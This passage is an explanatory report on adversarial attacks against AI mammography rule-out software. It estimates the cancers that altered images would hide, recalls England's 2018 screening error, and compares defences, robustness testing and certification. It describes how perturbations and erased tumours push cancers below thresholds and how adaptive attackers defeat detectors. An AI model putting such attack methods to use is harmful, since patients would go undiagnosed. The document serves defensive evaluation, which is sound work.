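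| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 134 | 121 | 95 |

The paper's headline result, that a 36% cut in caseload would cause no additional missed cancers, holds if *r* is 30%, but if *r* is 10%, the same threshold would add 17 missed cancers. Nobody has measured *r*, and Bernstein and colleagues say that their percentages are hypothetical. They propose measuring it by having radiologists read the same exams with and without rule-out. Their data came from only one site, where radiologists could use tomosynthesis when it was available. Mirai saw only two-dimensional images, so the comparison may be unfair to the software.

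Some women are worse off even when a programme breaks even. At the 0.05 threshold with *r* at 30%, 30 women lose a diagnosis and about 39 other women gain one. The framework also doesn't account for someone deliberately changing scores. An attack would move cancers from the exams that radiologists read to those they don't, so a programme that set its threshold to break even would no longer do so.

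### The effect of an attack on 100,000 women

Imagine a programme that screens 100,000 women, of whom 630 have a cancer that double reading would find. If ordinary rule-out misses 2.7% of these, it misses 17 and leaves 613. Now suppose that someone alters a share *a* of all exams at random, and that altering an exam with cancer gets it ruled out with probability *s*. The number of extra cancers missed is

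613 × *a* × *s*.

With *s* at 95.5%, the success rate for erased tumours in the Pittsburgh experiment, the results are as follows.

| Exams altered | Extra cancers missed | Total missed | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17 | 6.1 |
| One woman with a visible cancer | About 1 | 18 | 6.1 |
| 1% at random | 6 | 23 | 6.1 |
| All | 585 | 602 | 0.3 |

No study has measured all three inputs in one programme. The 630 matches the detection rate of standard double reading in the Spanish AITIC trial, the 2.7% comes from a commercial product in Norway, and the 95.5% comes from a test of 44 images on an American research classifier. The 95.5% is the least reliable because the Pittsburgh team did not test a rule-out threshold. If only half to two-thirds of the altered exams were ruled out, a 1% attack would hide 3 or 4 cancers, and an attack on every exam would hide roughly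 300 to 400.

*Breast density and breast cancer-specific survival by detection mode* reports that 11.9% of women with screen-detected cancers died of breast cancer during follow-up, compared with 23.2% of women whose interval cancers appeared within 24 months. If being missed raised a woman's risk of dying of breast cancer by that whole difference, the 6 extra misses would cause roughly 0.7 deaths on average, the 17 ordinary misses about 2, and the 585 about 66. The real numbers are probably lower, because lead time and tumour biology account for part of the difference.

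The programme would be unlikely to notice an attack on 1% of exams in its results. The attack would hide about 6 cancers, but chance alone makes the number found vary by about 25 either way (the square root of the 613 cancers found). An attacker would have to alter about 8.5% of exams, hiding some 50 cancers, for the drop to be twice that variation.

A targeted attack is even harder to detect, because it would raise the programme's total only from 17 missed cancers to 18. For a targeted woman with a visible cancer, it would raise the chance of a miss from 2.7% to more than 95%. A miss could lead to a later stage at diagnosis, harsher treatment and a higher risk of death. A low average miss rate is therefore no evidence that a particular woman is safe from someone who wants to harm her.

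### Tracing the women in England's 2018 screening error

The programme's own costs begin when someone discovers the failure. The 1% attack would cause about 6 more women's cancers to be missed, but the programme would not know who those women were. It would have to check every exam that no radiologist had read, which would mean about 65,000 exams if the share were similar to AITIC's.

In 2018, England's screening programme had to trace women on a larger scale because of a supposed failure to send invitations, not because of an attack or a misread scan. In May, Cancer Research UK's *450,000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported official estimates that 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation since 2009, and that this had shortened the lives of 135 to 270 of them.

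Later that month, Pharmafile's *Breast cancer screening scandal potentially involves even more women* (2018) reported an analysis by Peter Sasieni, of Queen Mary University of London, that put the number of women potentially involved above 502,000. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) explains the official counts, which fell instead.

| When | Women affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | About 206,000 | Data from about 30% of screening centres |
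| 2 May | 450,000 | Highest possible number, including women who had moved or died |
| 4 June | 195,565 | More recent data |
| Later in 2018 | About 122,000 | Women offered an extra screen |
| December | About 5,000 | Women the review found should have had an invitation and did not |

Most of the confusion came from a 2013 specification under which screening should continue until women reached 71. The programme had always worked by calendar year, however, and most of the women had already had what it treated as their final screen. The review concluded that the specification was probably a mistake. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018), published on the same day as the review, still described a system failure affecting more than 120,000 women.

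Screening units learned of the incident on the day of the public announcement and received their lists of women over at least two weeks. Public Health England set up a national helpline, which sometimes gave incorrect advice. Women under 72 got an appointment automatically, and older women could ask for one. Staff worked evenings and weekends to fit in the extra screens, and many women remained anxious until they had their results. After an attack on rule-out, a programme could spare most women another visit by rereading the stored images first, unless the attacker had erased tumours from those images.

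The estimate of deaths was even less certain than the number of women. Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) objected that the media were reporting it as fact. The women were also at the edge of the age range with good evidence. A University of Oxford account of screening policy quotes an independent panel that in 2012 called the effect of screening outside ages 50 to 69 "very uncertain". Even if the official death rate was right, the estimate was for 450,000 women. At that rate, there would be about 37 to 73 deaths among the 122,000 women offered a screen, and two or three among the 5,000 who had really missed one.

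## Making the classifier harder to fool and detecting altered images

If an altered mammogram gets past earlier protections, the classifier scores it like any other. A vendor can train the classifier to score altered images correctly. It can also put a detector in front of the classifier to send suspicious images to a radiologist. Both defences have done well in some published tests, mostly against faint noise, but both have drawbacks on ordinary exams, which make up nearly all of a screening programme's work.

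### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the classifier's average error on labelled images as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after the most damaging change the budget allows. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues write this aim as a minimum with a maximum inside it. With a limit on each pixel, it becomes

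min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *d* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; *θ*), *y*) ], where |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*.

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *y* for the correct label, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label.

The computer works through a small batch of images at a time. It first approximates the inner maximum for each image. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the allowed limit. It repeats these steps several times (seven in their experiments) to get close to the worst change. For the outer minimum, it holds the altered images fixed, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The new weights have different weak points, so the computer has to calculate new perturbations for the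 next batch.

In the toy classifier described earlier, the worst change lowers the log-odds by *e* times the sum of the weights' sizes, so shrinking that sum makes the classifier harder to fool. Suppose training sets 900,000 of the million weights to zero, and the exam with cancer still starts at log-odds of 2.0. The attack that used to lower the log-odds to −2.94 now lowers them only to about 1.5, a probability of 0.82. But the classifier also loses any weak clues in the 900,000 pixels it now ignores, so it may do worse on unaltered images.

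For a real network, the search only approximates the worst change, and it covers only changes within the chosen limit. Training against faint noise therefore gives no assurance that the classifier can handle erased tumours or rotated images.

Each step of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. Mouton and colleagues used ten steps, so training took roughly ten times as much computing as usual. A vendor does this extra computing once for each version of its model, and scoring an exam takes no longer than before.

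The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is harder to accept. On Mouton's five sets of medical images, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. But the trained networks were still right on 57% to 74% of images under a strong combination of attacks, while ordinary networks were right on almost none. A larger training budget lowered accuracy on unaltered images slightly further.

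Joel and colleagues don't report this loss separately for mammograms, but their results imply it was about 6 percentage points. After a detector removed the attacked images, the ordinary classifier was right on 76.4% of the rest and the adversarially trained one on 70.4%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* likewise concludes that adversarial training often trades accuracy for robustness and rarely restores the original performance.

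The trade-off is not inevitable, though. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues added a penalty for giving different answers to the clean, attacked and contrast-adjusted versions of the same image. On their 9,173 mammograms, this method resisted attack better than the six alternatives up to a budget of 8, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. At most attack strengths, plain adversarial training was no more than 5 points better than no defence. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, adversarial training cut the success rate of the strongest attack from nearly 50% to 7% without harming performance. When the training also covered locating the object, the rate fell to 13%, again without harming performance. That model only had to find faint objects in a CT test object, which is much simpler than finding cancer in a breast.

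### The price in missed cancers

For a screening programme, the loss that matters most is in sensitivity. The number of extra cancers missed is

women screened × share with cancer × loss of sensitivity.

*Synthesizing lesions using contextual GANs improves breast cancer classification on mammograms* (Wu, Wu and Lotter, 2020) puts the share of screened women with cancer at around 0.5%. At that rate, 100,000 women would include 500 with cancer, and each percentage point of sensitivity lost would mean 5 more missed cancers. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, 7.9 per 1,000 women including interval cancers, it would mean about 8 more. If sensitivity fell by the full 6 points implied by Joel's results, the software would miss 30 to 48 more cancers per 100,000 women. Accuracy and sensitivity can change by different amounts, so a buyer needs the vendor's figure for sensitivity at the rule-out threshold.

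A loss of one point is about as harmful as the 1% attack in the earlier example, which hid 6 cancers among 100,000 women, but the loss occurs every year, whether or not anyone attacks. If a defence stopped that attack completely but caused 5 more cancers to be missed each year, it would be worthwhile only if the attack were likely to happen in at least five years out of six. The defence is easier to justify against sabotage of every exam, which would hide far more cancers but be much easier to notice.

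When a defence makes the classifier miss more cancers, a programme can lower the rule-out threshold until sensitivity returns to its previous level, but radiologists then have to read more exams. A fair comparison between a defended and an undefended product therefore holds either the number of missed cancers or the number of exams read constant and compares the other.

### Robust feature learning in Pittsburgh

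Hao, Arefan and colleagues, in *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples*, tried to keep the benefit of adversarial training without the loss of accuracy. They used 9,548 mammograms, made up of the images from the 2021 Pittsburgh study and 5,202 from a public Chinese database. Their method, adversarially robust feature learning (ARFL), adds a term to the loss that is meant to favour features closely linked to the correct label, on the theory that a small perturbation can more easily reverse a weak link. The term is

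*R* = −(1/*K*) × the sum of *σ*(|*h*ₖ × *y*|) over all *K* positions,

where *h*ₖ is the strength of a feature at one position in the network's last convolutional layer, *y* is 1 for cancer and −1 otherwise, and *σ* is a function that squeezes large values towards 1. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus 10 × *R*.

The published formula does not quite match the paper's idea. Because *y* is always 1 or −1, taking the absolute value removes it, so *R* rewards strong features whatever the label. Only the ordinary part of the loss connects those features to cancer. Strong features may still be harder for faint noise to overwhelm, but that is not the explanation the paper gives.

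The researchers compared ARFL with three other published methods. DSBN keeps separate internal settings for clean and attacked images, TRADES penalises a network when an attack changes its output, and MIRST trains on perturbations of several strengths. The table gives the AUC on clean images, then on attacked ones.

| Training | Pittsburgh images | Chinese images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.692 → 0.588 | 0.649 → 0.415 |
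| Attacked images only | 0.617 → 0.569 | 0.455 → 0.437 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 0.657 → 0.596 | 0.678 → 0.663 |
| Half clean, half attacked, with ARFL | 0.693 → 0.678 | 0.688 → 0.673 |
| DSBN | 0.541 → 0.547 | 0.547 → 0.555 |
| TRADES | 0.637 → 0.632 | 0.648 → 0.619 |
| MIRST | 0.630 → 0.636 | 0.644 → 0.648 |

ARFL combined with a half-and-half mixture had the best AUC under attack on both datasets, and on clean images it did at least as well as ordinary training. On the Chinese images, nearly all of the improvement came from the mixture, and ARFL added only 0.01. ARFL added more on the Pittsburgh images, but the results without it varied widely between the five rounds of testing (a standard deviation of 0.094). Hao and colleagues report a significant advantage only over training on attacked images alone, which they suggest did badly because the datasets were small.

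The attacks in the test were also very weak. The researchers trained with a per-pixel budget of 0.01 but tested with 0.0001 so that the changes would be invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0001 is less than half a grey level in an image with 4,096 levels, and rounding would erase the changes when the file was saved. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that use the full training budget.

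The same team also worked on edited tumours. Carey reports in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* that a classifier trained in the usual way on images from the team's generators reached an AUC of 0.999 on edited images but only 0.412 on clean ones. The researchers call this "label leakage". The classifier had probably learned to recognise traces of the generators, which reveal the correct label if one generator edits only cancers and the other only healthy breasts. Buyers should therefore be suspicious of such a high AUC under attack. A method modified to prevent the leakage scored 0.637 on edited images and 0.630 on clean ones, compared with 0.461 and 0.668 for ordinary training.

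### Detectors that check each image first

A detector checks only whether someone has altered the image, and leaves the classifier unchanged. Joel and colleagues compared five detectors on chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were neural networks that examined the images directly, and three were simpler statistical methods that used features extracted by a network. The researchers trained all five on clean images and on images altered with one multi-step attack, then tested them against that attack, a closely related one, and a single-step attack.

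The table shows the percentage of images that each detector correctly identified as clean or altered. The altered images were made with the related multi-step attack, using a per-pixel budget of 0.004. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

| Detector | Chest CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet network | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet network | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
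| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The two networks were almost perfect on mammograms, but they were not reliably as good on other images or attacks. Against the single-step attack on brain MRI, the ResNet detector got only 73.3% right, while the random forest, the weakest method on mammograms, got 96.5%. All the detectors did worse when the perturbation was very small. Joel and colleagues consider such perturbations less dangerous because they change fewer of the classifier's answers, but one could still push a cancer's score below the rule-out threshold if it was already close.

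On a mixed set of clean and altered mammograms, the classifier was right 50% of the time with no defence, 67% with adversarial training and 76% with the ResNet detector in front of it. The 76% excludes the altered images that the detector caught, which someone in a clinic would still have to read. Using both defences gave 70%, less than the detector alone, because the adversarially trained classifier was less accurate on clean images. On brain MRI, adversarial training did better than the detector, with 88% compared to 74%.

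*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that needs no training. It adds a little random noise to the image, scores it again, and checks how far the score has moved. Noise barely changes the score of a clean image but tends to disrupt an adversarial perturbation, so the score of an attacked image moves back towards its value before the attack. The detector repeats this eight times and raises an alarm if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation seen in clean images. In tests on three networks and four attacks, using chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, it caught 94.8% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean images.

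This detector depends on real networks responding nonlinearly to changes in an image. In the linear toy model, noise of 3% would move the log-odds by only about 0.03, with or without an attack, so the detector would catch nothing. The attacks in the experiment also stopped once the classifier's answer had flipped, so many of the altered images probably lay just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back. An attacker aiming for a rule-out threshold would push the image further past the boundary. The researchers argue that a perturbation that survives the noise is hard to make, but they did not try to make one. Defences that stop known attacks have often failed against attackers who know how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed this for thirteen published methods.

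### What false alarms add to the reading list

Under rule-out, only low-scoring exams need a detector, since radiologists read the others anyway. In the earlier example, a programme of 100,000 women left 65,000 exams unread. A false-alarm rate of 1% would send 650 of those back to radiologists. With double reading, that adds 1,300 readings to about 70,000, an increase of just under 2%. The extra readings would take about 11 hours a year at 30 seconds each, PRAIM's median for an exam with neither a tag nor an alert.

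The extra workload rises quickly if the 1% applies to each image, because a screening exam has four. If false alarms on the four images are independent, 3.9% of exams would trigger at least one, adding about 5,100 readings. The noise-based detector's 3.0% rate would add nearly 15,000, or 21% more reading. False alarms on the same woman's images probably occur together, so the true numbers would be somewhat lower.

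Joel's results do not establish the false-alarm rate in screening. The mammogram test set contained at most about 565 clean images, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 0.5%. All of those images came from women with a known lesion, whereas most screened women have none.

If only one exam in a year has been altered, radiologists will see hundreds of false alarms for one real one, so they can't treat an alarm as evidence of an attack. This doesn't matter much if the alteration is faint noise, because radiologists can still read the mammogram themselves. But reading it may not help if someone has erased the tumour.

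### Cleaning, ensembles and earlier exams

Input cleaning tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier scores the image. Simple methods such as smoothing and JPEG compression did little in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, where smoothing raised the attacked classifier's AUC from 0.444 to 0.458 and compression raised it to 0.465. Adversarial training achieved 0.536 at best, only slightly better than guessing. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images, which supports sending suspicious exams to a person.

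A more elaborate method uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step, so that the perturbation disappears along with the noise. *NADD* (2026) reports a record accuracy under attack for this approach, but it is only 44.23%, on everyday photographs. NADD also uses much more noise than earlier versions, which could be a problem for mammograms, where the only sign of a cancer may be a cluster of tiny calcifications. If the method removed them too, the classifier would miss the cancer.

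An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of one model run several times with random variations. Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested the second kind in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*. A screening programme could require every model to score an exam as low risk before ruling it out, so an attacker would have to fool them all. Radiologists would have more exams to read, because the models' scores would also conflict on some unaltered exams. The models should differ in architecture and training data, because a perturbation that fools one model is more likely to fool similar ones.

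Software can also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which could expose an edit that removed something visible at the last screen, such as a harmless calcification. But a new tumour would not be in the earlier images, so a mammogram with that tumour erased would match them. Women attending their first screen have no earlier images to compare. Zhou and colleagues also found that faint noise can fool models that use earlier exams.

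### Choosing a defence

| Defence | What it covers | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Faint noise within the training budget | About ten times the computing, and often some accuracy | Larger changes and erased tumours |
| ARFL | Very faint noise, in tests by one team | Little accuracy in those tests | Attacks of realistic strength |
| Input detector | Noise similar to that in its tests | Extra reading after false alarms | Attackers who know the detector, very small changes |
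| Input cleaning | Some faint noise | Possible loss of fine detail | Most of the damage, in the chest X-ray test |
| Ensemble | Noise tuned to one model | Several models to run, and more exams to read | Noise that transfers |
| Earlier exams | Edits that remove an old finding | Access to past images | New tumours, faint noise, first screens |

A detector is the better first purchase for a programme that uses rule-out. When it wrongly flags a clean image, the result is an extra reading, while a less accurate classifier can lead to missed cancers. A detector also leaves the classifier unchanged, so earlier trial results for that product still apply to the exams the detector passes. Adversarial training produces a new classifier, which needs a new threshold and new evidence of its accuracy.

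A defence should do little harm to routine screening performance, because it may never face an attack. Shandong Wu, of the Pittsburgh team, told Carey in 2023 that the risk was "relatively low" but could grow as hospitals use more of these models. An adversarially trained product is still worth choosing if the vendor can show, on the programme's own past exams, that it misses no more cancers than the original product with the same reading workload. A buyer worried about erased tumours should prioritise file signatures over all six defences, because a signature check doesn't depend on what the change looks like.

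## Testing a system's resistance before it is used

A programme that plans to use rule-out needs to know how often an attack could get a cancer past the product's defences. The direct way to find out is to attack a copy of the system and count the failures. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) discusses a 2019 proposal to require such testing before machine learning is used in health care, though a model wouldn't have to withstand the strongest known attack.

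The hospital and the vendor should both authorise the test in writing. The test runs on an isolated copy of the system, never on live patients, and uses copies of old exams with known outcomes. The testers must keep the altered images out of the hospital's archive, where someone could later mistake them for real ones.

### From intended use to report

Testers first write down the intended use, including the software version, the X-ray machines and what happens to a low-scoring exam. They also fix the rule-out threshold, because an attack that fails at one threshold may succeed at a higher one. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) compares two medical AI systems whose uses called for completely different tests. One was tested against six kinds of attack, while the other had to be shown to work on American patients after training on Chinese data, so passing either test would reveal little about the other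 risk.

Testers next decide how much the simulated attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends white-box testing, which assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the system and its defences work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) objects that few real attackers would have a particular hospital's model and data. Both white-box and black-box tests are useful, but the white-box result is the safer basis for a decision about rule-out, because a system that resists a thorough white-box attack should also resist a black-box one, while the reverse isn't true.

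The testers should try a range of perturbation budgets and state how they measure each one. At the largest budgets, they need to check that the cancer is still visible. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, clinicians' readings stayed the same for only 73.8% of altered images when several diseases were in question. If an alteration changes what a radiologist sees, the test no longer measures resistance to faint noise. Radiologists should therefore read a sample of the altered mammograms without knowing which images were altered, and the testers should run a separate test for images with erased tumours.

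The exams should show biopsy-proven cancers of every main subtype, in both dense and non-dense breasts. The programme's own archive is a better source than public collections, which can't fully meet this need. CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms, has 1,345 images with cancer and a known breast density, 713 from non-dense breasts and 632 from dense ones, according to *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026). But the images come from only 751 women and are scans of film. A product designed for digital mammograms may respond differently to them, and its vendor may have used them in training.

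Each altered file then goes through the whole image-processing chain, from the gateway to the reading list. A change that fools the classifier alone may disappear when the software shrinks the image, or may have less effect once the software combines all four views. Carlini and colleagues want the simulated attacker to have access to the full chain, so the attack can adapt to every step. If the gateway checks signatures, the testers should test that check separately and then switch it off. Otherwise it would reject every altered image, and the testers would learn nothing about the classifier.

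The final report should describe the attacks, give the system's results on unaltered exams, and show how the attacks' success rate rises as larger changes to the images are allowed. It should also break down the results by cancer subtype and breast density. A success rate measured at only one limit on image changes is not enough, because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit.

### Counting cancers pushed below the threshold

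The most useful measure for rule-out is the attacked false-negative rate, the share of correctly flagged cancers that an attack pushes below the threshold:

*A* = (cancers with *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *f*(*x* + *d*) < *t*) / (cancers with *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*).

Suppose a test uses 309 exams with cancer, and the software misses 9 of them before any attack. If the attack pushes 30 of the other 300 below the threshold, the attacked false-negative rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%, and the software has missed 39 of the 309 cancers in total.

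When testers try several attacks on an exam, they should count the cancer as hidden if any attack succeeds, because a real attacker can choose whichever one works on that exam. Two attacks that each hide 10% of the cancers could together hide 20% if they work on different exams, but averaging their results would give only 10%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many cancers a system misses because cancers are so rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a system that labeled every exam cancer-free would be 99.4% accurate while missing every cancer. In test sets with more cancers, accuracy still combines missed cancers with false alarms. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a drop in mammography accuracy to 23.9%, but that figure doesn't show how many cancers the classifier missed.

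AUC can understate or overstate how well an attack hides cancers. An attack that lowered the log-odds of every exam by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged, because the exams would stay in the same order, but it could push every cancer below the threshold. An attack that raised every healthy exam's score above every cancer's score would reduce the AUC to zero without hiding any cancers.

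*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) shows that, even without an attack, a system can have nearly the same AUC on two vendors' images and still score them differently. The study tested Transpara 1.6.0, an earlier version of the AITIC software, on 17,777 screening exams from Siemens and Hologic machines. The AUC was 0.93 for Siemens and 0.92 for Hologic. The software gave its top score of 10 to 90.1% of the cancers on Siemens images and 81.8% of those on Hologic images, though this gap could be due to chance because there were only 81 and 33 cancers. The median score across all exams was 5.83 for Siemens and 4.86 for Hologic, a statistically significant difference. A single rule-out threshold near the middle of the scale would therefore leave a larger share of the Hologic exams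 unread.

### How many cancers a test needs

If the attacks fail on all 300 flagged cancers, the true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have missed the vulnerable cases by chance. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of no successes in 300 independent exams is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 1% at 95% confidence.

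The table gives the same limit for other sample sizes. The last column shows how many screening exams would contain that many cancers at the AITIC trial's double-reading rate of 6.3 per 1,000.

| Flagged cancers tested, none hidden | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Screening exams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 8,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 16,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 48,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 480,000 |

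A large test can still include too few cancers of one subtype. If 50 of the 300 cancers were triple-negative, the limit for that group would be 5.8%. Counting images instead of women, as in the Pittsburgh study, would also make the sample look larger than it is.

The upper limit on the success rate applies only to the attacks the testers tried, on cancers like the ones they sampled. Testing 3,000 cancers with a weak attack would give a very precise estimate of how often that attack succeeds, but no upper limit for a better one.

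### Tests that make a system look safer than it is

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers and found that most of them had several faults.

| Choice made in the study | Studies out of 16 | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One collection of images | 16 | Results vary widely between collections |
| One network architecture | 9 | Another architecture may respond differently |
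| Only white-box attacks | 11 | Real attackers may know less |
| No strong defence included | 14 | The results don't show what a good defence can do |
| Only two possible answers | 9 | Real chest X-rays can show several diseases |

The last fault matters less for breast screening, where the software does have to separate two groups. The researchers also noted that 14 of the studies used potentially strong attacks but ran them with very few steps and a limited budget.

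One set of experiments covered seven networks, three collections of chest X-rays and 18 diseases. By one measure, one network was about ten times as robust as another, but which network was most robust depended on the measure used. The researchers concluded that earlier claims of 100% success for a standard multi-step attack were far from true in general.

That conclusion is doubtful, because one of their results suggests their attack was too weak. When they raised the per-pixel budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the share of images on which the network's top answer was still correct rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, so a thorough search would fool the network at least as often. The researchers suspected that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

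An attack can also fail because the defence hides the gradient that the attack relies on. Rounding pixels to a few coarse grey levels, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow, although images that would fool the classifier still exist. Randomness has a similar effect because the gradient changes each time the software scores the image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found hidden gradients in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partly by estimating the gradient, either with a smooth approximation of the step that hid it or by averaging over the randomness. The noise-based detector and the diffusion cleaning described earlier also use randomness, so their results need checking against attacks designed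 for them.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test has this problem. A single-step attack may succeed more often than one with repeated steps, or a black-box attack more often than a white-box one. Random noise may cause errors that the gradient attack missed. The attack may also succeed less than 100% of the time even with no limit on how much it can change the image. It should always succeed in that case, because the attacker could replace the whole mammogram with a healthy one.

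Even a strong attack can give misleading results if testers don't adapt it to the product. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on Goodfellow's single-step method, which was never meant as a stress test, or on the same attack that the vendor used in adversarial training. AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks that Mouton and colleagues used on their adversarially trained networks, gives better evidence than a single-step test. But because its set of attacks is fixed, it can still miss a weakness specific to one product.

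If the budget is unrealistically small, saving the file may erase the change, as could have happened with the very faint attacks in the ARFL experiment. If it is unrealistically large, a person may easily notice the change, although that matters little under rule-out. Limits on pixel changes also cover only some of what an attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues defend them as a minimum standard, because a system that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

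Labels are another source of error, because experts don't always agree on what an image shows. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that chest X-ray collections differ on which diseases are most probable, and that one collection has a separate label for uncertain cases. If the original label was wrong, an attack that changes the classifier's answer may have corrected it. A biopsy largely solves this problem for breast cancer, but it doesn't show whether the cancer was visible on the mammogram. Several radiologists should judge that independently, and the test report should give separate results for the cancers they disagree on.

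### Certificates from random noise

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial image. Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated distance can alter the classifier's answer on a particular image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) developed a widely used way to obtain this guarantee.

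Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the mammogram and adds different random noise to each. The original classifier labels every copy either "rule out" or "send to a radiologist", and the majority label becomes the final answer. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that label, the answer can't change for any perturbation shorter than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share *p* below it. With *σ* = 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the certified radius is a straight-line (Euclidean) distance of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

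The formula is based on the worst possible arrangement of the votes, in which the 1% of noisy copies with the other label all lie beyond a flat boundary. Changing the mammogram shifts the whole cloud of copies, and in this case the attacker shifts it straight towards that boundary. The boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's center, so the attacker has to shift the cloud that far before half the copies get the other label. Any other arrangement requires a shift at least as large.

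A radius of 0.58 is small for a mammogram. The toy attack's change of 0.00494 to each of a million pixels has a length of 4.94, more than eight times the radius. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the same pixels would shift each one by about two grey levels out of 4,096. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside the radius, although they may still fail.

More noise can extend the radius, but it hides detail. Certifying a length of 4.94 with the same 99% vote would need noise of about 2.1, more than twice the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on everyday photographs:

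| Radius | Noise | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct with a certificate at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. That may help with a large tumour in a mammogram, but probably less with calcifications only a few pixels wide. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly in practice because ordinary networks are less accurate on images with added noise. Training on noisy images helps, but a vendor that retrains its classifier has to measure accuracy again.

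Certification also takes a lot of computing time. The software can't score every possible noisy copy, so it estimates *p* from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each photograph on their hardware and gave certificates with at most a 0.1% chance of error. At that speed, four images for each of 100,000 women would take one processor about 17 months, and mammograms are larger than those photographs. With noise of 0.25, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is about 0.95, even if they all get the same label. *RRISE* (2026) replaces thousands of noisy evaluations with one pass through a second network that estimates the radius, with closely matching results.

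If a ruled-out exam has a certificate of 0.58, no perturbation smaller than 0.58 caused the "rule out" answer, because the original image would also lie within that radius and would have got the same answer. But as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a certificate doesn't prove that the answer is correct or that nobody has altered the image. A classifier that ruled out every exam would get certificates for all of them and miss every cancer. An attacker who makes a larger change can also produce a mammogram that gets its own certificate.

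These certificates also do not cover rotations or erased tumours whose length exceeds the radius. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who can see the certificates could use them to guide the search. They think the only reliable signal is the absence of a certificate. A rule-out programme could therefore send every exam without a sufficiently large certificate to a radiologist. An attacker could then force extra readings but would need a larger change to hide a cancer. This remains a proposal for the future, since research on certified robustness in medical imaging has only recently begun, according to *CalCErt* (2026).

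### When the vendor will not share the model

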